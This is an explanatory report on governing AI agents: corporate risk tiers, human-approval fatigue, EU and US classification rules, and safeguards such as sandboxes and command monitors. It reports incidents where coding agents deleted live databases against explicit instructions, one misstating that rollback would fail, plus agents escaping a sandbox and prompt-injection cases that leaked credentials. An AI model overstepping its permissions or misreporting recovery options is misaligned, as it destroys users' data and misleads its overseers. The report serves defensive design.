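MSD, the drug maker known as Merck in the United States, has 75,000 employees and uses agents for work such as drafting clinical trial protocols. It assigns each agent to one of five levels of agency, based on factors including its actions, permissions, data access and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a light review. Those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's software architects, with testing where appropriate. For the highest levels, MSD is also building software that checks agents' actions against company policy as they run, which it plans to finish before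 allowing that much autonomy.

This system lets a large company decide quickly which agents deserve a specialist's time. Its weakness is that human oversight is one of the factors. If oversight lowers an agent's level, an agent that can make large payments might get a lighter review because someone approves each payment. Reviewers would then be assuming that the approver pays attention, which they ought to check. ARC's worked example had a similar flaw, since it gave a compromised model a low score because of a control already in place.

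MSD treats agents in bought software separately and, by default, confines each one to its own product. Many business products now include an agent that the vendor has tested only within that product. An agent in a sales program, for example, could update sales records but not reach the company's research files. This keeps harm from spreading to other systems, although the agent could still damage everything in its own product.

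### OCBC: leaving the decision to people

Before a private bank accepts a wealthy client, it has to establish that the client's money is legitimate. Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank, uses agents to extract information from tax records, company reports and property documents, and to draft and check the source-of-wealth report. IMDA lists three limits on the agents: each has a narrow task, starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and makes no decisions about clients. Staff review the work after the agents have assessed the documents and again at the end.

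The agents can change little directly, but they can cause harm through the people who read their reports. In the worst case, a report leaves out a warning sign and the bank opens an account for a money launderer. According to Bank of Singapore (2025), a report used to take 10 days, because a client's relationship manager had to read hundreds of pages, and now takes an hour. Managers review and refine the draft, and then internal review teams assess it. A reviewer could fairly easily catch an invented salary by checking a payslip, but to notice a missing fact they would have to read the documents that the agents were supposed to save people from reading. The bank reports that accuracy has improved substantially but gives no figures.

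OCBC's own descriptions give the agent more freedom than IMDA's do. In OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data*, the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks". This may mean that a workflow starts the agent, which then chooses its own subtasks, but even that is more freedom than IMDA's wording suggests. OCBC (2026) describes a newer platform, HELIOS, that expands the work. It completes much of the background check before a relationship manager approaches a prospective client, and also suggests whom to approach. People remain responsible for the decisions, but agents now influence which clients they consider.

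### Task, agent or decision

The companies rank different things, which becomes clear if the shop from the first section adopts each system:

| Company | What it ranks | Effect on the shop's agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayos | Types of task | Answers order enquiries alone, needs approval for larger refunds, cannot send bulk email | A dangerous request that looks like a routine one |
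| MSD | Whole agents | Gets one high level because it can run code, even when it only looks up an order | Differences between the agent's tools |
| OCBC | Steps towards a decision | Drafts every refund, and staff decide | Errors and omissions in what staff read |

Dayos's approach is closest to a worst-case ranking because it attaches controls to actions, but it is also the easiest to get wrong, since someone has to sort every request correctly. MSD's approach is better suited to deciding how thoroughly to review an agent before launch, and a company could use it alongside Dayos's. The shop could also split its agent in three, so that the part that looks up orders gets a low level and only the part that runs code gets a high one. OCBC's approach makes sense where a person must be accountable for each decision, but it would be slow for $12 refunds.

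There is no evidence on which approach prevents more harm. The companies describe their own systems, and none gives an error rate or the number of incidents. Dayos says it saves $121,000 a year in licence fees but doesn't say how often its audits find mistakes or its engineers reject a fix. It also uses the case to advertise Hero. The selection is likely to be favourable, since the government had asked for examples of responsible deployment, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the digital ministry.

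### When a person has to approve

IMDA recommends human approval in four situations:

- **High stakes:** editing sensitive data, final decisions in fields such as medicine and law, or anything that could create legal liability.
- **Irreversible actions:** permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour:** for example, an agent opens a database that has nothing to do with its work.
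- **Limits set by the user:** for example, purchases above a certain amount.

Read literally, the second item covers every email and refund from the shop. Elsewhere, IMDA describes a lighter arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. The company then has to decide how much irreversible loss it can accept without a person's approval.

The form of approval also varies. IMDA suggests a yes or no for straightforward actions, a chance to edit more complex plans, and a written reason for high-risk decisions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the software should refuse it.

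### Why people approve by habit

Users of Anthropic's programming agent show other signs of habit besides their high approval rate. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

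One cause is the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. In its example, a reviewer answers five requests carefully, but one who is asked about every routine action gets tired and approves the dangerous request along with the rest, so more oversight produces a worse result. The paper's results come from modelling, not tests on people, but they are consistent with Anthropic's testers refusing fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

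Another cause is that many requests don't give the user enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved a user who had approved actions automatically and 31 involved an uninformative request, with some reports in both groups. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, which even an attentive user can't judge from the prompt alone. Because these are all reports of failures, they can't show how often approval works.

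Work pressure may also contribute. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving, and that agent developers should not treat them as signs of trust.

Asking users to write their own rules does not necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with two other designs. Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 required the agent to ask again when the situation arose. The agents then took 148 actions that went beyond their task, 133 of them with the user's approval. A rule against ever sharing private data would have stopped every such overreach without blocking anything the tasks required. That result supports barring agents from some actions entirely, as Dayos does in Tier 3.

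Anthropic offers a more favourable explanation for some of this behaviour. Its study of agent autonomy found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching the work as a whole. This is a sensible way to supervise programming, where most mistakes are reversible, but it would not help with a payment that goes through in a second. The higher interruption rate is also weak evidence that experienced users catch dangerous actions, because users mostly interrupted for ordinary reasons, such as to supply missing technical details or because the agent was slow.

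The same study found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks are not always dangerous, but IMDA lists complexity as a factor that makes errors more likely, so oversight seems to be less common where mistakes are more likely.

### Fewer and better approvals

People seem to pay more attention when they review a plan than when they review individual requests. Users of Anthropic's programming agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety, but they suggest that users have read the plan. Dayos's Tier 2 may benefit from this, since the engineer receives a diagnosis and a proposed fix instead of a bare command.

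Clearer requests should help too. Tencent's programming agent, another of IMDA's cases, explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects. Its default permissions are less convincing. Approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, but approval to run a shell command, which can do far more damage, can be permanent for a project or command. Tencent partly makes up for this by asking again when a familiar command looks suspicious.

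Software can also take over much of the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. However, an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

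IMDA suggests checking whether approvers are paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how long they take. But a low rejection rate may not mean they are inattentive, because a good agent gives them little to reject. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting a harmless request that looks dangerous and seeing who approves it, as Anthropic did with its testers.

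The choice of approver also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody oversee work they benefit from approving. Dayos's Tier 1 goes against this advice when the person who wants access also confirms the request. At Bank of Singapore, relationship managers have an interest in winning clients, so the separate review teams are the more important check.

For payments, a person can approve a limit in advance instead of each transaction. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, does this with the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets the records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so a malicious instruction cannot make it reveal them. Singapore's central bank has worked with OCBC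 and seven other companies on a similar proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Under the proposal, banks would check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before a payment or trade goes through.

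## EU and US federal rules: risk set by purpose or by highest impact

Dayos, MSD and OCBC could each decide what to rank, but a government has to choose one measure of risk for thousands of organisations whose agents it has never seen. The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. US federal security standards classify them by how much damage a failure could do, and the worst possible failure sets the level for the whole system. The same agent can get completely different ratings under the two measures.

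### One agent, two jobs

The AI Act reserves most of its demanding duties for "high-risk" systems, which Article 6 divides into two kinds. The first is a system that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The second is a system whose intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure.

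Suppose a company has an agent that reads documents, runs code, changes database records and sends email. The personnel department first uses it to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Annex III lists recruitment, so the agent is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify ranking tools as high-risk even when recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to the decision.

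The company then gives the same agent, with the same tools, to its IT department, which uses it to install updates, change settings and delete old files on the servers. The agent could now destroy every record the company holds, yet it would normally no longer count as high-risk. Annex III covers digital infrastructure, including cloud services and data centres, but only its safety components. The European Commission interprets these as systems that directly protect people or property from physical harm, and only in organisations that a member state has officially identified as critical. Its example is a system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Software that manages trouble tickets or predicts network load is not covered. An agent that could wipe a customer database is also not covered, because lost data is not physical damage.

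*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, may cover some server agents. Under the new wording, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component. An agent that runs a water supplier's control servers might therefore qualify, however its provider describes it. This is close to a worst-case test, but the preamble still ties a safety function to the purpose that the provider determines, so it is unclear how far the new wording reaches.

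The European Commission proposes to treat a vague description of an agent's purpose as a reason to put the agent in the stricter class. If a provider presents an agent as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding CV sorting in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs.

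Adding a human reviewer does not lower the class either. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change what a system is for, and it treats oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. This avoids the weakness in MSD's levels, where human oversight can help an agent qualify for a lighter review. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents, because the Commission assesses agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system. A part can fall outside the class if it is separable and does not influence the decision. For example, a tool that only converts CVs between file formats could qualify, as long as it does not profile people.

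These guidelines are a draft, and even the final version would not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the Act asks of a high-risk system

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. Four articles matter most for agents:

| Article | Requirement | For the recruitment agent |
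|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | The provider identifies and reduces risks throughout the system's life, as far as design, development or technical information reasonably can | Tests for bias against groups of applicants; no tools that the task does not need |
| 12: record-keeping | The system automatically logs events while it operates | A record of each score, the documents behind it and every tool call |
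| 14: human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | A recruiter can restore a rejected applicant and halt the agent |
| 25: responsibility along the supply chain | Whoever rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns another system into one, takes on the provider's duties | An employer that turns a general office agent into a CV screener becomes its provider |

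Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness may not help much, given how many testers in Anthropic's coding experiment approved the dangerous command. For a CV screener, a stronger measure would be to have recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications before they see the scores.

Providers usually judge whether their own systems comply, and an outside body assesses them only in limited circumstances. The European Union now lists agentic AI among the technologies for which outside assessors can seek designation. The listing helps determine who may assess an agent but adds no requirements for the agent itself.

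None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. The amendment moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national assessment bodies were running late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

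A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a CV screener in November 2027 could stay exempt by leaving its design unchanged, which gives it a reason not to improve the product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### When someone adds a tool

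An agent can gain a tool long after its assessment. The EU AI Act has no rule specifically for this, but a high-risk system needs a new assessment if the new tool counts as a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Suppose the recruitment agent could only read CVs when its provider assessed it, and someone later adds an email tool for rejections. The change is probably substantial if the tool sends rejections before a recruiter can override them, because that undermines the oversight Article 14 requires. It is probably not substantial if the tool only saves drafts for a recruiter to send. An employer that makes a substantial change itself becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on all of a provider's duties.

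Suppose the server agent gains permission to delete backups. The company could previously restore anything the agent deleted, but now one bad command could cause permanent data loss. A worst-case ranking would move the agent to the top. The agent would remain outside the Act's high-risk category because its purpose is still to administer servers.

A provider can make the first case more predictable by listing in the original assessment the tools the agent may later receive and the most each tool may do. Additions within those limits would then be changes the provider had planned. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and these may settle how much a new tool matters.

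Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must give anyone who takes over its duties technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a restriction and uses a general-purpose agent to screen CVs would have to prove compliance without a right to the documents it needs.

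### The criticism that the Act regulates the wrong thing

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act governs particular models and systems and assumes that their risks stay fairly stable once they are on the market. But an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, all of which can change while its purpose stays the same. In such cases, they write, "heightened risks are not met with heightened regulatory obligations." The server agent with access to backups is an example.

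Gardhouse and colleagues also object to how duties are divided. The deployer usually chooses the tools and permissions, but most of the duties fall on the provider. Deployers of high-risk systems have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that deployers need not implement the oversight measures that providers must design. That may overstate the gap. If the instructions for use forbid connecting a payment tool without an approval step, a deployer who connects one anyway has broken a duty. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge the duty to follow instructions but doubt that it clearly extends to complex oversight mechanisms, and no court has ruled on the point.

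Article 9 has a similar limit, since it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. This still includes some risks from an agent's tools and code execution, because a provider can design the agent to accept only tools from an approved list or to run code only in a sandbox. Article 9 is harder to apply to a deployer who removes such a restriction.

Their doubts about the stop button in Article 14 are partly convincing. Automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the event that should trigger it, but a person watching the agent can also withdraw its access. Returning the system to a safe state is harder. If the recruitment agent has already emailed 300 rejections, stopping it prevents further emails but does not recall the ones it sent.

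Companies that make tools for agents often fall outside the Act's main roles. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that such a company is the provider of neither the model nor the system, so the Act relies on contracts. The European Union has strengthened those contracts a little. A supplier whose tool becomes part of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give, and breaches can now lead to fines. But the rule exempts tools available to anyone under a free and open-source licence. If an agent uses a free MCP server from a volunteer's website, the agent's provider gets no such agreement and has to examine the code itself.

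It is less clear what would work better. California and New York have passed laws that place the heaviest duties on large AI developers instead of on particular systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this avoids classifying each system but may miss a dangerous agent from a small company. They suggest that lawmakers look at the tools, permissions and interfaces around agents, and at existing contract, tort and financial law, but leave the details to later work. Sorting by capability, as Singapore's ARC framework does, would detect when an agent gained a wholly new kind of action, but not necessarily the change involving the backups, because the server agent could already manage files.

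### Why purpose still matters

Permissions are a poor guide to harm when the harm comes from a judgement. Suppose the company removes all the recruitment agent's tools, so that it can only print a ranked list of the applicants whose CVs it receives. Because the agent then has no write path, an assessor who looked only at what agents can change would rate it among the lowest risks, beside the tool that reads the shop's opening hours. Yet the list could keep disabled applicants out of interviews for years without their ever seeing it.

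The European Commission classes recruitment systems as high-risk because, it says, hiring is the main way into the labour market and employers know far more about the process than applicants do. In one of its examples, a system checks applicants' backgrounds and flags some as high-risk. A person formally reviews the files, but in practice an employer may set flagged applicants aside before anyone opens their files. Bank of Singapore's agents could do harm in the same way, through a report that a reviewer trusts.

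Gardhouse and colleagues cite Wilson and Caliskan (2024), who found that résumé screening with language models disadvantaged candidates by gender and race, a harm that no limit on tools would have prevented.

A worst-case ranking covers these harms too in principle, but someone who works from a list of permissions is likely to miss them, while someone who asks what the agent is for would find this one at once. A regulator can also check purpose before a product goes on sale, when nobody yet knows which tools each customer will connect. These are good reasons to keep purpose as one test, but they do not explain why it should be nearly the only one. A company can apply both tests and follow the stricter result.

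### The US rule: the highest rating sets the controls

US federal agencies set risk by the harm a security failure could cause. Under FIPS 199, a 2004 standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency gives each type of information in a system three ratings, for the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people read it), integrity (someone wrongly changes or destroys it) or availability (people cannot get to it when they need it). Each rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic.

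Likelihood plays no part in these ratings, so a rare catastrophe cannot drop out as it can under some of ARC's thresholds. For each of the three qualities, the system takes the highest rating of any information it holds. A companion standard from 2006, FIPS 200, then gives the whole system the highest of those three results:

**system level = highest of (confidentiality, integrity, availability)**

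Take an imaginary benefits agency whose agent answers questions about public programmes, reads applicants' files and changes the bank details to which payments go. The agency might rate the information like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public guidance | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| Applicants' files | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Payment instructions | Moderate | High | Moderate |
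| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **High** | **Moderate** |

The payment instructions rate high for integrity because false bank details could divert a month's income from thousands of families, and that rating alone makes the whole system high-impact.

The level determines the baseline, the set of controls from which the agency starts. In the 2020 edition of NIST's SP 800-53B, counting the extra requirements that strengthen a basic control, the baselines contain:

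| Level | Controls in the baseline |
|---|---|
| Low | 149 |
| Moderate | 287 |
| High | 370 |

Without the payment tool, the agency's system would be rated moderate-impact. The tool therefore adds 83 controls, which apply to the whole system, including the part that only answers questions about public programmes. The number of controls is a rough guide to effort, since one control may need a written policy and another a year of engineering.

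### When separation pays

The highest-rating rule gives the agency a reason to split the agent into separate systems. One could answer questions from public guidance alone and start from the low baseline. A second could read applicants' files and use the moderate baseline. Only the third system, which would change bank details, would need the high baseline. Each system needs its own assessment, but they can share some controls, such as building security.

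The split works only if the question-answering agent can no longer damage the information that rated high, for example by sending a command that changes someone's bank details. The payment system therefore has to refuse any request that the sender has no authority to make.

The EU and US standards treat splitting a system among several agents in opposite ways, and each approach makes sense for the harm it is meant to prevent. The European Commission ignores a split when the parts still contribute to one decision about a person, because a rejected applicant is affected the same way whether one agent or five produced the rejection. The US standards give credit for a split because an agent that cannot reach the payment instructions cannot corrupt them.

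The US approach also handles new tools better in one respect. If the agency connects its question-answering agent to payroll, the new information raises the system's rating, and the controls should become stricter to match. But because the highest rating sets the baseline for the whole system, a system that rates high only for availability also starts with the strictest baseline for confidentiality. Agencies can correct this by tailoring, which means removing or adjusting controls and recording why.

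The EU's test fills the larger gap in the US federal method. A CV screener could keep every file secret, store every score accurately and run without interruption while systematically rejecting older applicants, and none of the three ratings would reflect the problem. Anti-discrimination law would still apply, but it does not set the baseline. The standards are also written for federal information systems, so a private company can use the method but doesn't have to.

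### NIST's planned controls for agents

Agencies wrote these baselines into their procedures before language-model agents existed, and the baselines suit such agents imperfectly. SP 800-53B requires least privilege in the moderate and high baselines but not in the low one. Leaving it out is reasonable for an ordinary website that holds only public information, but not for an agent that can run code, even if that agent is rated low.

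NIST's remedy is an overlay, which *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as a fully specified set of controls, with guidance, that results from tailoring a baseline. An overlay for agents could, for example, add least privilege at every level and explain what it means for a tool's credentials, so that each agency would not have to work this out alone.

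The agent overlays do not exist yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. NIST also intends to address components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings. It released the concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI, not agents, in January 2026. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The updated page lists no draft of either agent overlay, so an agency that deploys a low-rated agent today has to add least privilege on its own initiative.

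## The Replit database deletion: limits on code and write access

US federal baselines don't bind private companies, which decide how much access to give an agent. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

### Nine days with a coding agent

Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who run software businesses. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he blogged about using Replit on 12 July. Replit's agent builds apps from descriptions in everyday language, a practice programmers call vibe coding. It writes the code, runs it and works with the app's database. Lemkin spent more than 100 hours over nine days using it to build an app for SaaStr's community.

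Before the deletion, he had declared a freeze on all changes. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025) quotes another of his instructions, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". SaaStr's own account, *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, reports eleven warnings in capital letters.

During the freeze, the agent queried the database, got empty results and ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

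Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, published by Fortune, that the agent responded to Lemkin's questions by saying it had panicked, run unauthorised commands and ignored the instruction to wait for approval. It also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". This confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text and may have no access to the real cause. The claim about "months of work" also seems inconsistent with the nine days of coding.

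The agent could have done more damage by telling Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr says the agent did not have access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

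Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Within days he announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks, documentation access for the agent, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

### The missing boundary

Lemkin's app had a single database, so the agent tested its work on the same records the live app used. SaaStr admits that nobody there had realised this. There was no boundary where software could have blocked a command from the development side. The freeze was only text in a conversation, and SaaStr writes that Replit offered no way to enforce one.

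Of the changes, only separate databases would have prevented the deletion. Better rollbacks and documentation help after a deletion has happened. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a true freeze, because users have to leave it whenever they want the agent to build something.

Replit has since made the boundary fairly strict. Under the rules in Replit's *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the live database that Replit manages, and it reads live data through a read-only copy. Three gaps remain or remained until recently:

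- **Publishing.** If the agent deletes a column from the development database, publishing the app applies the same change to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for the user's approval.
- **Copied apps.** Under an older system, a copy of an app kept the original's database address, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin's loss.
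- **Outside databases.** Some developers connect a database from another company and store its password in their Replit workspace. What the agent can do there depends on that password, not on Replit's rule.

As with the shop's customer records, read-only access does not prevent leaks.

### Why running code has no natural worst case

The cap on the shop's refund tool fixes its worst case. Running code has no such limit, so its worst case depends on its surroundings:

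**worst case of running code = worst action that any file, network route or credential within reach permits**

A list of approved tools does not show everything an agent can do. If an agent may read files, edit files and run Python programs, the permission to run Python includes the other two. A Python program can also open network connections and start other programs. For this reason, when a user turns on the automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Anthropic suspends any rule that approves all Python programs, along with similar rules for other languages. It concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Some agents also write their own new tools, which a list made in advance cannot include.

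Indirect routes make the problem worse. Suppose the team gives its agent no permission to deploy (put a new version of the app into live use). Many hosting services deploy automatically when someone uploads code to a particular branch, or line of development. The hosting company Railway describes this arrangement in its *Changelog #0288* (2026). An agent that can upload to that branch can deploy, even if its list of tools doesn't include deployment. It could also edit the file that controls when and how the hosting service deploys, then wait for a colleague's next upload.

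The new version then runs with the live system's passwords. Railway lets administrators hide a live environment's settings and logs from ordinary team members, who can still trigger a deployment by uploading code. An agent with the same rights could write and deploy a program that uses the database password without being able to read the password itself.

The team therefore needs a control on deployment as well as on the agent. It can require a second person to approve any change to the live branch or the deployment file, or it can turn off automatic deployment. Railway added a clear switch for this in May 2026.

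### PocketOS and the forgotten token

A second deletion, in April 2026, shows how much a single credential can add to the worst case. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

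It needed an access token for that, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. A single nine-second request deleted the live database. The latest backup he could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

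Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main facts. The token had no short expiry date and gave access to everything in the account. A deletion on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the same deletion through its programming interface took effect at once.

The two accounts differ on the tokens and the backups. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab writes that they only appeared to be deleted and that Railway also keeps separate copies off site. Railway recovered all the data after Crane published his post.

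The incidents have a lot in common:

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule against the action | Yes, repeated eleven times | Yes, in the tool's and the project's instructions |
| Separate test and live systems | No | Yes, but one token worked in both |
| Agent's access to live data | Direct | Through a token for another purpose |
| Chance to undo the deletion | Rollback, which the agent said would not work | None through the route the agent used |
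| Data recovered | Yes | Yes, after more than 30 hours |

In both cases, a written rule was the only safeguard against the deletion. Crane concludes that the token system and the software that carries out the deletion must enforce such rules. He is in a dispute with both suppliers, but Railway's changes support this conclusion.

### Separate systems and narrow credentials

Separating test and live systems limits a mistake in the test system to data that nobody needs. The separation fails if a credential stored in the test environment also opens the live system, as happened at PocketOS. A team can check for this by finding every password and token stored in the test environment and looking up what each one can access.

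Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do if it finds one. Railway restricts *where* a project token works, which would have protected PocketOS if the token had belonged to the staging environment. But a token for managing the live site's web address has to work on the live site. Unless it is also restricted by *action*, it might still be able to delete the live database. Crane asks for both kinds of limit.

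Short-lived credentials address a different problem. If someone creates a token for one job and forgets it, an agent that finds it after it expires can't use it. Railway's MCP server issues short-lived tokens for projects that the user selects, and leaves none on the user's disk. But even a token that lasts only an hour allows enough time for a nine-second deletion, so tokens also need a narrow scope.

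It is even better if the agent never holds the real credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code uploads code to GitHub. The agent works in a sandbox with a limited credential that only an intermediary program outside the sandbox accepts. The intermediary checks that the upload is going to the right branch, attaches the real credential and forwards the request. Someone who takes over the sandbox can't steal the real GitHub credential, because it is never stored there.

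### File and network isolation

A sandbox needs to limit both files and network connections. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret file it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system around it to regain network access.

These limits hold even when the model does not detect a harmful request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt with a harmful step among its routine instructions. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The request came from the user, so it did not look like an attack. A sandbox that blocked access to either the credentials file or the outside address would have stopped all 24.

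Isolation can also reduce the number of permission requests, which people tend to approve out of habit when there are many. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut these requests by 84%.

Limits on an agent's access can be partial. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a user can give the agent read-only access to a folder, read and write access, or read and write access without deletion. The last option stops the agent from deleting the folder's files, although it can presumably still overwrite them with nonsense.

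Network limits are easy to overestimate because an agent can still send data out through an approved site. Cowork could connect to Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Cowork upload a user's documents through that approved connection to a stranger's account. Anthropic concluded that approving a site means approving everything the site lets a visitor do, and it now also checks whose credential each request carries. If the shop lets its code environment connect to a file-sharing site to fetch one spreadsheet, the agent can probably also send files out through that site.

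### When the sandbox fails

Sandboxes can fail too. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation got out and broke into another company's systems. A sandbox is therefore also a component with its own worst case, in which an agent gains access to everything the sandbox was blocking.

For the shop, the effect of a sandbox failure depends on where the sandbox runs. If it runs on the server that holds the customer database, a failure returns the code environment to the top of the ranking. If it runs on a separate machine that holds only the anonymous sales data and no passwords, an escaped agent would still need to break into another system.

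Anthropic's experience suggests distrusting custom-built components first. The standard isolation software in its products has held up, and the failures came from components Anthropic had built around it. One company's record is limited evidence, but more people have also tried to break widely used software.

A sandbox can reduce how much an agent is able to damage, but it can also lengthen the time before anyone notices the damage. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its sandbox, and Anthropic offers them activity logs after the fact instead of live monitoring.

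### Checks on destructive commands

When work needs live access, an organisation can check each command before it runs. Claude Code's automatic check uses a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A fast filter checks each command first and sends any it flags to a slower stage that reasons about the command.

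Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage makes the check tolerable to use because it clears most of the harmless actions that the filter stops. But adding it also more than doubles the number of real oversteps the check misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

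In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but overestimated what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

At a miss rate of 17%, an agent that attempts four such actions has a 53% chance of getting at least one through, if the misses are independent.

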